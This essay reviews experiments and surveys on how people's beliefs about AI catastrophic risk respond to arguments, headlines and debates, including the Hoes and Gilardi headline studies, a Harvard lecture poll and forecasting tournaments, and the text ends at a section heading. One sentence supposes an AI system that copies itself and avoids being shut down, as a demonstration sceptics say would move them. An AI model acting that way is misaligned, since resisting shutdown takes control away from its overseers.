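There seems to be no published experiment on inoculating people against arguments for or against taking AI catastrophic risk seriously. Several related studies don't test this. Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, tested persuasion by showing short explainers to 100 people, and reports that they became more concerned about AI and more supportive of regulation. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed an audience before and after a talk and discussion, but didn't later challenge what people had come to believe.

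In *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, Komissarov (2026) applies McGuire's theory to AI, but to how people use chatbots rather than to beliefs about catastrophic risk. Komissarov argues that students who have been fooled by AI are more resistant to being misled than students who have only heard that it makes things up, and proposes courses that let students experience such failures in manageable doses. Komissarov offers informal classroom observations and describes the idea as untested.

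An experiment on AI risk could work around the lack of an agreed answer by scoring participants only on claims that researchers can check. It would need false claims that make AI sound more dangerous, false claims that make it sound safer, and true claims of each kind. A true alarming claim is "Some AI experts think extinction is close to certain", and a true reassuring one is "the median superforecaster in 2022 put extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%". One group would read refutations of both kinds of false claims, a second would read refutations of only the alarming ones, a third of only the reassuring ones, and a fourth would read something unrelated.

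The researchers would then calculate discernment and response bias separately for alarming and reassuring claims. If people who had read only about alarming errors also began to reject true alarming claims, the prebunk would have taught them to distrust one side. The researchers could also record each person's estimate of catastrophic risk, but they should not score it as right or wrong. A changed estimate might be a reasonable response to losing a false belief, or it might reflect the same distrust. People's answers to the true claims would help the researchers tell which.

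## Randomised tests of AI risk messages

Researchers have tested messages about AI, including some about extinction, in several large randomised experiments. The experiments varied the topic, slant or wording of what people read. None seems to have given everyone the same arguments in different orders, so they can show whether a message changes opinion but not whether it has more effect when people read it first.

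### Extinction headlines and present harms

Critics who call talk of extinction a distraction predict that people who read about extinction will become less worried about the harms AI is causing now. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments that tested this prediction with 10,800 people. They published their hypotheses before collecting data, then recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

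Three groups of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text. The headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity for one group, its present dangers for another, and its benefits for the third. A control group saw no headlines. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like those in *The New York Times*. The experiment varied the topic of the headlines and did not test the order of arguments.

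The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings, compared with seeing no headlines.

| What people rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of present harms within ten years (1 to 10) | Not reported | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
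| Impact of present harms if they occur (1 to 10) | Not reported | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. With that many tests, a few results will look significant by chance, so the significance labels are adjusted for this.

The headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about 7% of the length of the scale. The June experiment also asked this question on a 10-point scale, where the increase was 0.31 points and no longer significant after the correction. Hoes and Gilardi acknowledge that the capability question may mix up a harm's likelihood with its severity, so the result can't be converted into a change in the estimated probability of catastrophe.

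Only the drop in impact found in May supports the distraction argument. The larger June experiment found no such drop. Its figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.18 to +0.40, so a true fall as large as May's is unlikely. The other results for present harms show either a rise or no clear change. Perhaps any alarming headline about AI makes people a little more worried about AI in general.

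People can rate both kinds of risk highly, however, while the critics are mostly worried about competition for limited resources such as money, time and political attention. A government that can pass only one AI bill, for example, may have to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

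### Mock articles on benefits and risks

A longer text can change people's opinion of AI as a whole. Researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans in May 2024 for an experiment published in Science Communication in 2025. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. Some then read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, and others read one of similar length on its risks. Both covered the same subjects, including health care, jobs, public safety and education. On education, the benefits article promised personalised teaching, while the risks article warned that students might never learn to write and would spend more time with devices than with teachers.

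This was a test of framing. The table gives the effects on 7-point scales, compared with people who read only the definition.

| Question | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Do you support further development of AI? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
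| Is federal regulation important? | No clear effect | +0.21 |

The published text gives the same figures for whether benefits outweigh risks and for support for development. One pair of figures may be a copying error, so the effect on support is less certain than it looks.

The risks article had two to three times the effect of the benefits article. It also lowered people's confidence that science can solve problems (by 0.22 points) and made them more likely to agree that scientists should understand future problems before releasing more AI (by 0.31). People may give more weight to bad news about a new technology, or the risks article may have made a better case. We can't separate these explanations with only one article on each side.

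The experiment probably overstates the effect of an ordinary article. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article page, but the control group had no article and so wasn't screened this way. The people left in the two article groups were therefore likely to be more attentive than the control group and most news readers.

Much shorter messages have had much smaller effects. In 2021, Bingaman and colleagues tested a single sentence warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity", along with pictures. A message that short is closer to what someone takes in from a headline while scrolling. Support for developing AI was 55% among people who read the warning, 59% among those who read a positive sentence and 58% among those who read neither.

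### A packet of warnings

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger treatment. Between January and May 2026, they randomly assigned 815 Americans to read one of five packets of articles, and asked for their views before and after. One packet, which the researchers labelled "Doomsday", contained excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and other large-scale harms. One excerpt said that AI's capabilities might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons.

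The researchers reported Bayes factors, which here are how many times more likely the data are if opinions changed than if they did not. Among the 97 people who read the Doomsday packet, the Bayes factor was about 147,000 for a more negative view of AI's impact on society and 37 for less confidence in safety testing. The packet did not seem to change views on whether AI would replace human workers. The result for loss of human control, the topic closest to catastrophic risk, was inconclusive.

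The finding on society's future with AI is the most reliable, because people answered the same question before and after reading. For safety testing and loss of control, the researchers used different questions before and after, and everyone got them in the same order. If the later questions about safety testing tended to get more doubtful answers, measured confidence would have fallen whatever people had read.

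Hou and colleagues assigned the packets at random, but they analysed the Doomsday packet only by comparing its readers' answers before and after reading it. People may answer differently the second time for reasons other than the packet, which is also a weakness of surveys without random assignment, such as the one Kestin and Soares ran at a public talk. A better analysis would have compared the change in the Doomsday group with the changes in the other four groups, which also answered twice.

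The researchers used those four groups to test the effect of describing AI in human terms, which critics of AI coverage often complain about. Two packets used human terms and two described the same systems without them. One version of a passage said that nobody understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. When the researchers combined the results for chatbots and recommendation systems, the evidence favoured no difference between the two styles on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. An article's claims about AI therefore seem to matter more than whether it describes AI in human terms, at least in one sitting.

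### Messages chosen to mobilise people

Campaigners, unlike researchers who study belief, want to know which message will get people to act. In October 2025, the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes the results.

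Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the participant picked the most and least compelling. On average, a participant saw each message about three times. The messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction came next, then inequality and mental health, which people more often picked as least persuasive. Extinction came last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

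This test only compared topics with each other, and a message could rank last and still be effective. Suppose 60 in 100 people would sign a petition after reading about jobs, 40 after reading about extinction and 10 after reading nothing. The extinction message would get fewer signatures than the jobs message, but four times as many as no message. Measuring that effect would have required a group that read no message.

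A message's power to mobilise people is also different from its accuracy. Participants chose the messages that would move them to act. Trippenbach and colleagues did not ask whether participants thought the messages were true, or test whether reading them improved anyone's understanding, so a false claim about imminent job losses might have scored very well. The researchers were open about looking for effective campaign messages, and they regard extinction as a serious risk. The low score for extinction is therefore not evidence that the risk is small, or that the public thinks it is.

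Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why messages about extinction might do badly: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to relate to dangers outside their experience. The test measured none of these. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about extinction, which fits poorly with the first reason because they also concern mass death. The result fits the third reason more easily, because people have seen wars and photographs of Hiroshima. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that worries about global security raised the score for the weapons messages.

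People may also respond to different things than they say they would. An experiment on AI and jobs, which offered participants a real petition, shows that this difference can be large.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and balanced statements

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024 about the effects of AI and automation on work. These effects are less speculative than extinction because some have already happened. This makes the study a useful comparison, since people might treat arguments about extinction differently only because they find them far-fetched.

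Participants read one of three statements by an imaginary politician, or none. The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one said the future was uncertain and included both sets of predictions and promises. Those who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue.

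The table shows the effects in percentage points. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition.

| Outcome | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +6.7 | +4.0 |
| Gives job losses as an argument | −2.9 | +12.1 | +5.5 |
| Willing to sign a petition | −3.0 | No clear effect | −3.5 |

The balanced statement raised demand for intervention by 4 points, whereas averaging the effects of the two sides would have given a rise of about 2. The pessimistic half may have had more influence, as bad news did in the experiment with mock articles. But the balanced statement also included twice as many promised policies, which could have made intervention sound more normal. Either way, communicators can't assume that presenting both sides will leave opinions unchanged.

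Everyone in the balanced-statement group read the same text, which presented both cases. The experiment therefore tested the effect of presenting both sides but did not test whether their order mattered.

People changed their views most when they read a statement that contradicted them. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic about AI and work, and the pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic. Rabin and Schrag's misreading model predicts the opposite, but these statements were blunt and left little to misread. People who already agreed with a statement also had less room to move toward it.

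About 43% of all participants said they would sign one of three petitions, but only about 3% signed on the Change.org website, which they had to reach through a link at the end of the survey. In the survey, the control group chose the pessimistic petition slightly more often than the balanced one (17% and 16%), but on the website the balanced petition received 52% of signatures and the pessimistic one 36%. A test that relies on what people say would move them, such as Trippenbach and colleagues', could therefore rank messages differently from one that counts signatures.

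A couple of months later, the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again. They found no remaining difference between the groups in demand for intervention (p = 0.80) or in support for any particular policy. If the four groups were about equal in size, the survey would probably have detected a lasting effect of 6.7 points but could easily have missed one of 3 points. Donald Trump's election or the fall of the German government, which both happened between the two surveys, may also have made people forget a politician's imaginary statement. Still, this is the only one of these experiments with a follow-up, and it found no evidence that reading one message about AI changes policy views for long.

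### Does it help if an expert says it?

Many warnings about AI rely on who is giving them, but few experiments have isolated the effect of the speaker. *How scientific consensus messaging promotes public support* reports two experiments on AI for socially beneficial purposes. Telling people that scientists agreed about it led them to perceive more agreement, which was associated with more favourable beliefs, more hope and more support for research. The effect on support was indirect, which is weaker evidence than a direct effect because the later steps usually rest on correlations.

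In another online experiment, on AI's environmental impact, attributing the message to a scientist or a journalist made very little difference. The message's claims about the environment did change people's views on regulation and subsidies. Expert agreement may therefore persuade people more than a single expert's name does, but the two experiments used different subjects and can't settle that.

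Neither tested a warning about extinction. The nearest evidence comes from focus groups in July and August 2026, in which the polling firm Engagious had participants turn a dial to show their reactions as they listened. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that liberals found the argument that people should worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei do fairly convincing, while conservatives found it unconvincing. Participants supported the six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

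Engagious also recommends discussing current problems first, then emerging ones, then future ones. This may be good advice, but the firm did not randomly assign people to hear the same material in different orders. Listeners who liked a script that ended with future risks might have liked it just as much if those risks had come first.

### What participants had already heard

Everyone in these experiments had already heard of AI. If an earlier message has changed people's opinions, a researcher who repeats it may find no effect, because the earlier message also changed the control group's opinions. James Druckman and Thomas Leeper examined this problem, called pretreatment, in *Learning More from Political Communication Experiments* (2012).

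Suppose a warning raises a person's estimate of the risk by 10 points the first time they hear it and has no effect after that. The average effect in an experiment will be 8 points if 20% of participants have already heard the warning, but only 1 point if 90% have. A researcher who finds the 1-point effect might conclude that the warning hardly works, even though it raised every participant's estimate by 10 points when they first heard it.

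This matters for when each experiment took place.

| Experiment | Fieldwork | What varied | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | February to June 2024 | Topic | Same session |
| Mock articles | May 2024 | Frame | Same session |
| Battiston and colleagues | October and November 2024 | Frame, including a two-sided one | About two months later |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | October 2025 | Topic | Same session |
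| Hou and colleagues | January to May 2026 | Wording, plus one packet of warnings | Same session |

All of them came before September 2026. By then, people outside the AI companies were increasingly hearing the warnings as a safety alarm, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Earlier awareness was probably much lower. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* estimates it at about a quarter, based on a survey of 300 Americans. The post calls its method rough and treats the rise since previous surveys as more important than the figure itself.

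An experiment that repeated the extinction headlines today and found no effect therefore couldn't show whether the first hearing had already changed participants' beliefs or the message had never worked on them. To tell the two apart, a researcher could ask participants at the start what they had already heard, and see whether the message changes the beliefs of only those who had heard nothing. But people who still haven't heard that some fear extinction from AI probably avoid the news, and may respond to arguments differently for that reason.

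A researcher who attributes a null result to pretreatment is assuming that the effect of earlier messages has lasted or that the news has kept renewing it. If each warning's effect wore off within two months, as the effects of the statements about jobs seem to have done, people who heard a warning last year could respond again. The 2024 results suggest that saturation was incomplete, since five headlines still changed people's ratings nine months after leading researchers and company heads publicly called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority in May 2023.

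### The missing experiment

A direct test of order would give everyone the same two articles in random order, one arguing for concern about AI risk and one arguing for scepticism. The articles should be equally long and rated about equally convincing in a separate test, and neither should reply to the other. If the sceptical article began by rebutting the other, people who read it first would see a rebuttal of something they had not read, so the groups would differ in more than the order of reading.

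The main groups would differ in what they read first and in what they could read during the next three weeks.

| Group | First article | Next three weeks | Second article |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | Free choice of articles | S |
| 2 | S | Free choice of articles | C |
| 3 | C | Unrelated articles only | S |
| 4 | S | Unrelated articles only | C |
| 5 | Neutral | Free choice of articles | Neutral |

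The free-choice groups would get a website with an equal number of articles from each side, mixed with many on other subjects. The researchers would record which articles people opened, and people could choose to open none. Participants would give their views before the first article, right after the second, and again three months later.

Group 5 would show how much opinions drift without either article. It should still read something about AI, so that the other groups differ from it only in the arguments they read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) used a suitable comparison, randomly assigning AI experts to read either one of three warnings, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, or a *Wired* article about AI that avoided existential risk. Hoes and Gilardi's control group read no headlines, so some of the effect they measured could have come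 just from thinking about AI.

The researchers would calculate the order effect separately for the free-choice groups and the others. Miller and Campbell's results suggest that groups 3 and 4 will show recency on the day of the second article, so the survey three months later matters more. If people who read C first are more worried at three months only in the free-choice groups, selective reading is the most likely cause. If they are more worried in both conditions, the first article must have had some influence of its own.

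Participants could estimate the probability of extinction, rank AI against other dangers, and say whether they support particular policies. At the end, researchers could offer them a real petition to sign or further reading, to see whether they act on their answers.

Suppose researchers running such an experiment wanted an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the order effect in the free-choice groups and the order effect in the others. At the usual 5% significance level, the standard formula gives about 785 people in each of groups 1 to 4, or 3,140 in total. If half dropped out before the last survey, as happened in some of the inoculation experiments, the researchers would have to start with about 6,300, plus the control group. That is fewer than either Hoes and Gilardi or Battiston and colleagues recruited, but each person would have to take part for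 almost four months.

Outside news during those months, such as a resignation like Jacob Coxon's, would reach people in every group, so it would not bias the comparison between orders, but it might obscure the effect of two articles. The researchers could reduce that risk by starting batches of participants a few weeks apart, so that a large story would reach them at different stages of the study.

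It is still difficult to find people for whom the first article is a first exposure. Researchers could recruit in places where the media have covered AI risk less, but people there may respond differently from Americans. They could instead use a new argument that has not yet reached the news, but people will judge it by what they already think about AI.

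## What happens when people hear the case for AI catastrophe

Complete newcomers to AI risk are hard to recruit, but researchers can ask people what they believe, present the case for concern and ask again. A few have done this with lecture audiences and paid survey participants. The Forecasting Research Institute has done something similar with people who already held firm views, giving them months to argue with each other.

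### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public lecture at Harvard University on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, spoke for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections collected beforehand from academics and people in AI safety. One objection was that large language models learn from human writing, so they may be better able to understand human values than earlier kinds of AI. Questions from the audience took another 13 minutes.

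Kestin and Soares polled the audience anonymously before and after. For the main question, people estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%, and the researchers counted each answer as the middle of its range. The researchers could match the before and after answers of 89 people.

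The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but people chose from ranges, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another. Most people (61%) chose the same range both times, while 29 people moved up and 6 moved down.

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in percentage points |
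|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Only one of the 89 had heard nothing about the subject, and the totals imply that this person also moved up. Confidence rose too, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a 5-point scale. The largest increase, 0.80, was among people who were a little familiar with the subject.

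### Are newcomers easier to move?

People who already know an argument have less to learn from hearing it again, so it would make sense if the case for concern moved them less. But estimates before the event had no significant relationship with familiarity. If the case had a lasting effect of about 12 points, people who already knew it should have arrived with higher estimates than people who didn't. By the end of the event, the people who knew least tended to give the highest estimates.

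Perhaps the effect of hearing the case wears off, or people who read further come across objections that cancel it. In either case, the newcomers' rise might not have lasted. It's also possible that only newcomers who are already worried go to a lecture with that title. Kestin and Soares did not survey the audience again later, which would have helped test the first two explanations.

Another weakness is that the researchers asked about familiarity only after the event, when an hour of unfamiliar detail may have convinced some people that they had known less than they thought. If those who changed their estimates were especially likely to feel this way, newcomers would seem easier to persuade than they are.

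The result for experts comes from only two people, who each moved down by about one range. If each had been equally likely to move up or down, both would have moved down one time in four. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with objections such as the one about language models. That is plausible, but a sample of two is too small to establish it.

People whose estimates moved up also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign of belief updating. The added confidence is a sign that people felt they had learned something, but it doesn't show that anyone's estimate became more accurate, because a misleading talk could produce the same pattern.

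The audience was also unusual. In Katja Grace's 2023 survey, AI researchers gave an average probability of 16.2% on a similar question that lacked the assumption about unimpeded companies. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the Harvard audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left because they were unconvinced, the matched group leans toward people who found the evening persuasive.

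With no control group, the researchers couldn't tell how much answers would have changed without the talk. Some people may have felt they ought to give a higher number after a talk about extinction, though the anonymous poll reduced that pressure. Both researchers were also on stage, and Soares was there to argue for a book's conclusion. The researchers chose the questions, the speaker and most of the objections, though they didn't control how people voted.

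### Why the Harvard result is not an order effect

Everyone at the event heard the case for concern first and the objections afterwards. To measure an order effect, Kestin and Soares would have needed a second audience that heard the objections first.

If newcomers' estimates there had also risen by 12 points, the order of the arguments would have made no difference. A smaller rise would have meant primacy, and a larger one recency. The Harvard figures are compatible with all three results, but they suggest that newcomers' estimates respond to an hour of argument, whatever the order.

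Unlike a separate sceptical message, the conversation also let Soares answer each objection as it came up, as in McGuire and Papageorgis's refutational defences. This may have made people more resistant to those objections when they next heard them.

### Articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to raise public awareness of such risks, has tested material that people might come across on their own. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes a study by Alexia Georgiadis in which 500 American and Dutch adults each saw one of ten news articles or videos, with 50 people per item. The items included a CNN segment headlined with Stephen Hawking's warning, a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie and a 500-word explanation from *Vox*.

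Before and after reading an article or watching a video, participants listed events that could cause human extinction in the next century, in order of likelihood, and estimated the percentage chance of extinction caused by AI. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. On average, 40% of participants either ranked AI higher the second time or mentioned it for the first time, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the article or video. Videos raised the estimate by 4.8 percentage points more than articles did.

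For the ranking measure, Georgiadis recorded no effect when someone moved AI down the list. If 20% of participants had moved AI up at random and another 20% had moved it down, the measure would have shown greater awareness in 20% and no effect in the rest. The average percentage avoids this problem because it includes the people whose estimates fell.

As with Hoes and Gilardi's headlines, some of the change on both measures may have come just from thinking about AI. A control group that watched a video about AI and jobs would have helped rule that out.

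In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven new items, and added a question about concern on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Item | Rise in average estimate, in percentage points | Rise in concern |
|---|---|---|
| *Time*, article by Yudkowsky | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNN, interview with Stuart Russell | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC, interview with Gary Marcus | 9 | 1.3 |
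| *The Economist*, on AI going rogue | 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News, video on the White House's response | 8 | 0.7 |
| *Time*, article by Barten and Yampolskiy | 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News, article | 4 | 0.9 |

The Observatory suggests that people respond more to outlets they trust, but its study can't isolate trust because the items also differed in content and length. More than 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN or *Time*, compared with 55% to 62% for Fox News. The Fox video raised concern the least of any item, but it raised estimates as much as *The Economist* did. One *Time* article raised estimates nearly three times as much as the other, a difference that trust in the outlet can't explain. With 50 people per item, much of this ranking could be due to chance.

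For CNN and the Fox video, the median estimate moved much less than the average, so a few people with very large increases probably account for much of the rise in the average. In Sarnoff's experiment on sequential updating, a minority of participants similarly produced most of the order effect.

Neither study checked whether the changes lasted. Otto writes that about half of such effects persist, according to earlier research. Velez and colleagues found a similar share after three weeks when they tested a chatbot that discussed social media, but Battiston and colleagues found no remaining effect of their statements about AI and jobs after about two months. Both of the Observatory's samples came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. A commenter on Otto's post warned that Prolific's American users are more liberal and better educated than the public, and that 74% of them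 had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

### How many newcomers remain

The Observatory has also used the question about causes of extinction to track awareness over time. The question asks Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, and the Observatory counts people as aware if they mention AI, robots or computers unprompted. The share who were aware was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025. By the end of August 2026 it had reached 34%, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*.

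The latest survey had 300 respondents. If the one before it had the same number, the 95% confidence interval for the 10-point rise runs from about 3 to 17 points, so the increase is probably real, at least among people who use Prolific. The Observatory thinks awareness is now growing faster, perhaps because of media coverage of misbehaving AI systems over the summer, but it acknowledges that it has few data points. Sampling error could explain the apparent acceleration.

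Some of the other 66% may already know the argument about AI. Commenters on *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* pointed out that people can know it and still consider other dangers more likely. Nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid would fill all three answers. The Observatory's author replied that this probably makes little difference, because few people have three other serious worries about extinction. But the question asks for three answers whether or not people worry about them, so the objection seems stronger than the author suggests.

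The error can also go the other way. A respondent who writes "robots" may be thinking of a film and may never have come across a serious argument about AI. This person counts as aware but has not had the kind of first exposure that matters for order effects. The true share who know the case for concern could therefore be higher or lower than 34%.

The survey also came before Jacob Coxon's resignation in September. Many Americans must have heard since then that some experts fear extinction, so the claim itself is now new to fewer people. Far more people than that have probably never heard it argued at length. At Harvard, where people had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, almost everyone had heard some of the arguments, but those who had heard only a little still changed their views.

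### Months of argument between people who disagree

People with settled views behave differently. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and discussed them in teams over four stages. The organisers offered prizes for persuasive reasoning. Because the long-range forecasts could not be checked until 2100, they also rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say.

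The table gives the median AI forecasts that Hadshar reported with the Forecasting Research Institute. A catastrophe here means AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
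| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The groups agreed more about priorities, and both gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks.

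Karger and colleagues argue that this stalemate would be puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence as careful Bayesians. They think it makes more sense if people look for evidence that supports their existing view, especially on questions so distant that they won't face the embarrassment of being proven wrong. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

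Other explanations are less troubling. Many participants already knew the main arguments, so even a perfect Bayesian might have had little to learn. The discussion was also slow, and one participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details in the meantime. Others blamed dropouts and loyalty to teams.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested some of these explanations with a smaller group in April and May 2023. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the institute recruited 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it, and gave them eight weeks of reading, written discussion and video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by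 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Even that small convergence was partly due to events outside the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The two groups disagreed about what counts as good evidence. The concerned participants were willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. They started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. They distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration, such as an AI system that could copy itself and avoid being shut down.

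In Bayesian terms, the groups gave the same argument different likelihood ratios, so they would end up with different beliefs regardless of the order in which they heard the arguments. Nobody recorded which arguments these people had heard first, so their disagreement is not evidence for or against primacy.

### Comparing the size of the changes

Percentage points exaggerate the contrast between a 12-point change in one evening and a 0.02-point change in eight weeks, because an estimate near 50% has much more room to move than one near zero. Changes in odds are easier to compare. The table assumes that the Harvard newcomers began at the same average as the rest of the audience.

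| Group | Before | After | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard, a little familiarity | 50.5% | 62.5% | 1.6 |
| Harvard, everyone | 50.5% | 56.9% | 1.3 |
| Georgiadis's American and Dutch participants | 13.5% | 20.3% | 1.6 |
| Sceptics after eight weeks | 0.10% | 0.12% | 1.2 |
| Concerned participants after eight weeks | 25% | 20% | 0.75 |

The comparison is rough because the first three rows use averages and the last two use medians. Still, the concerned participants' odds fell by about the same factor as the whole Harvard audience's rose. People with settled views do change their estimates a little, but they take far longer. The newcomers' odds rose more after about an hour than either group of debaters' odds changed in eight weeks.

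### What events did to forecasters' views

By September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers four results, three on standard tests of AI models and one on the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, experts had given the actual outcomes a probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome that experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%.

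The experts had therefore given the Olympiad result almost four times the probability that the superforecasters had, which is a reason to trust the experts more about the speed of AI progress. It is weaker evidence about extinction. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Participants' accuracy was also not significantly related to how high they had estimated the long-term risks to be.

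In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters who answered gave a median estimate of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. Their median rose to 1% when they assumed that, by 2070, cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour or transform the economy to a similar degree. That is still below the 2% that the experts in the same survey gave without that assumption, so underestimating AI progress can explain only part of the disagreement.

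The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a separate panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panel members repeated a forecast they had made nine months earlier of how important AI will be by 2040, using a 10-level scale with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Between the summer of 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between them roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17.

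Most individuals barely changed their forecasts, with 74% staying within one level of their earlier answer. But the two groups' forecasts grew closer without an organised debate, probably because both groups had watched AI improve. The public began with the lowest forecast and changed it least, from 7.18 to 7.25.

There is less evidence on how dangerous experts think AI is than on how important they think it is. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel's experts how likely an AI catastrophe is by 2100, using the same threshold of 10% of humanity. Their median was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The tournament's experts had said 12% in 2022 without any assumption about speed, so there is no sign that experts have become more alarmed. However, the panels are different, and about 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective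 altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. The institute has not reported whether the 2022 participants have since changed their estimates of the chance of extinction.

Superforecasters in the new panel gave a median probability of 70% that AI would cause a major harm by 2050, compared with 62% among experts and 35% among the public. Major harm is a much lower bar than extinction.

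## What honest communication of AI risk requires

An hour of argument at Harvard raised risk estimates by about 12 points among people who knew a little about AI catastrophe. A skilled speaker could perhaps have done the same with a worse argument. Communicators who want people to understand the risk, not just worry about it, therefore can't judge their success by how far estimates move.

### Informing and persuading

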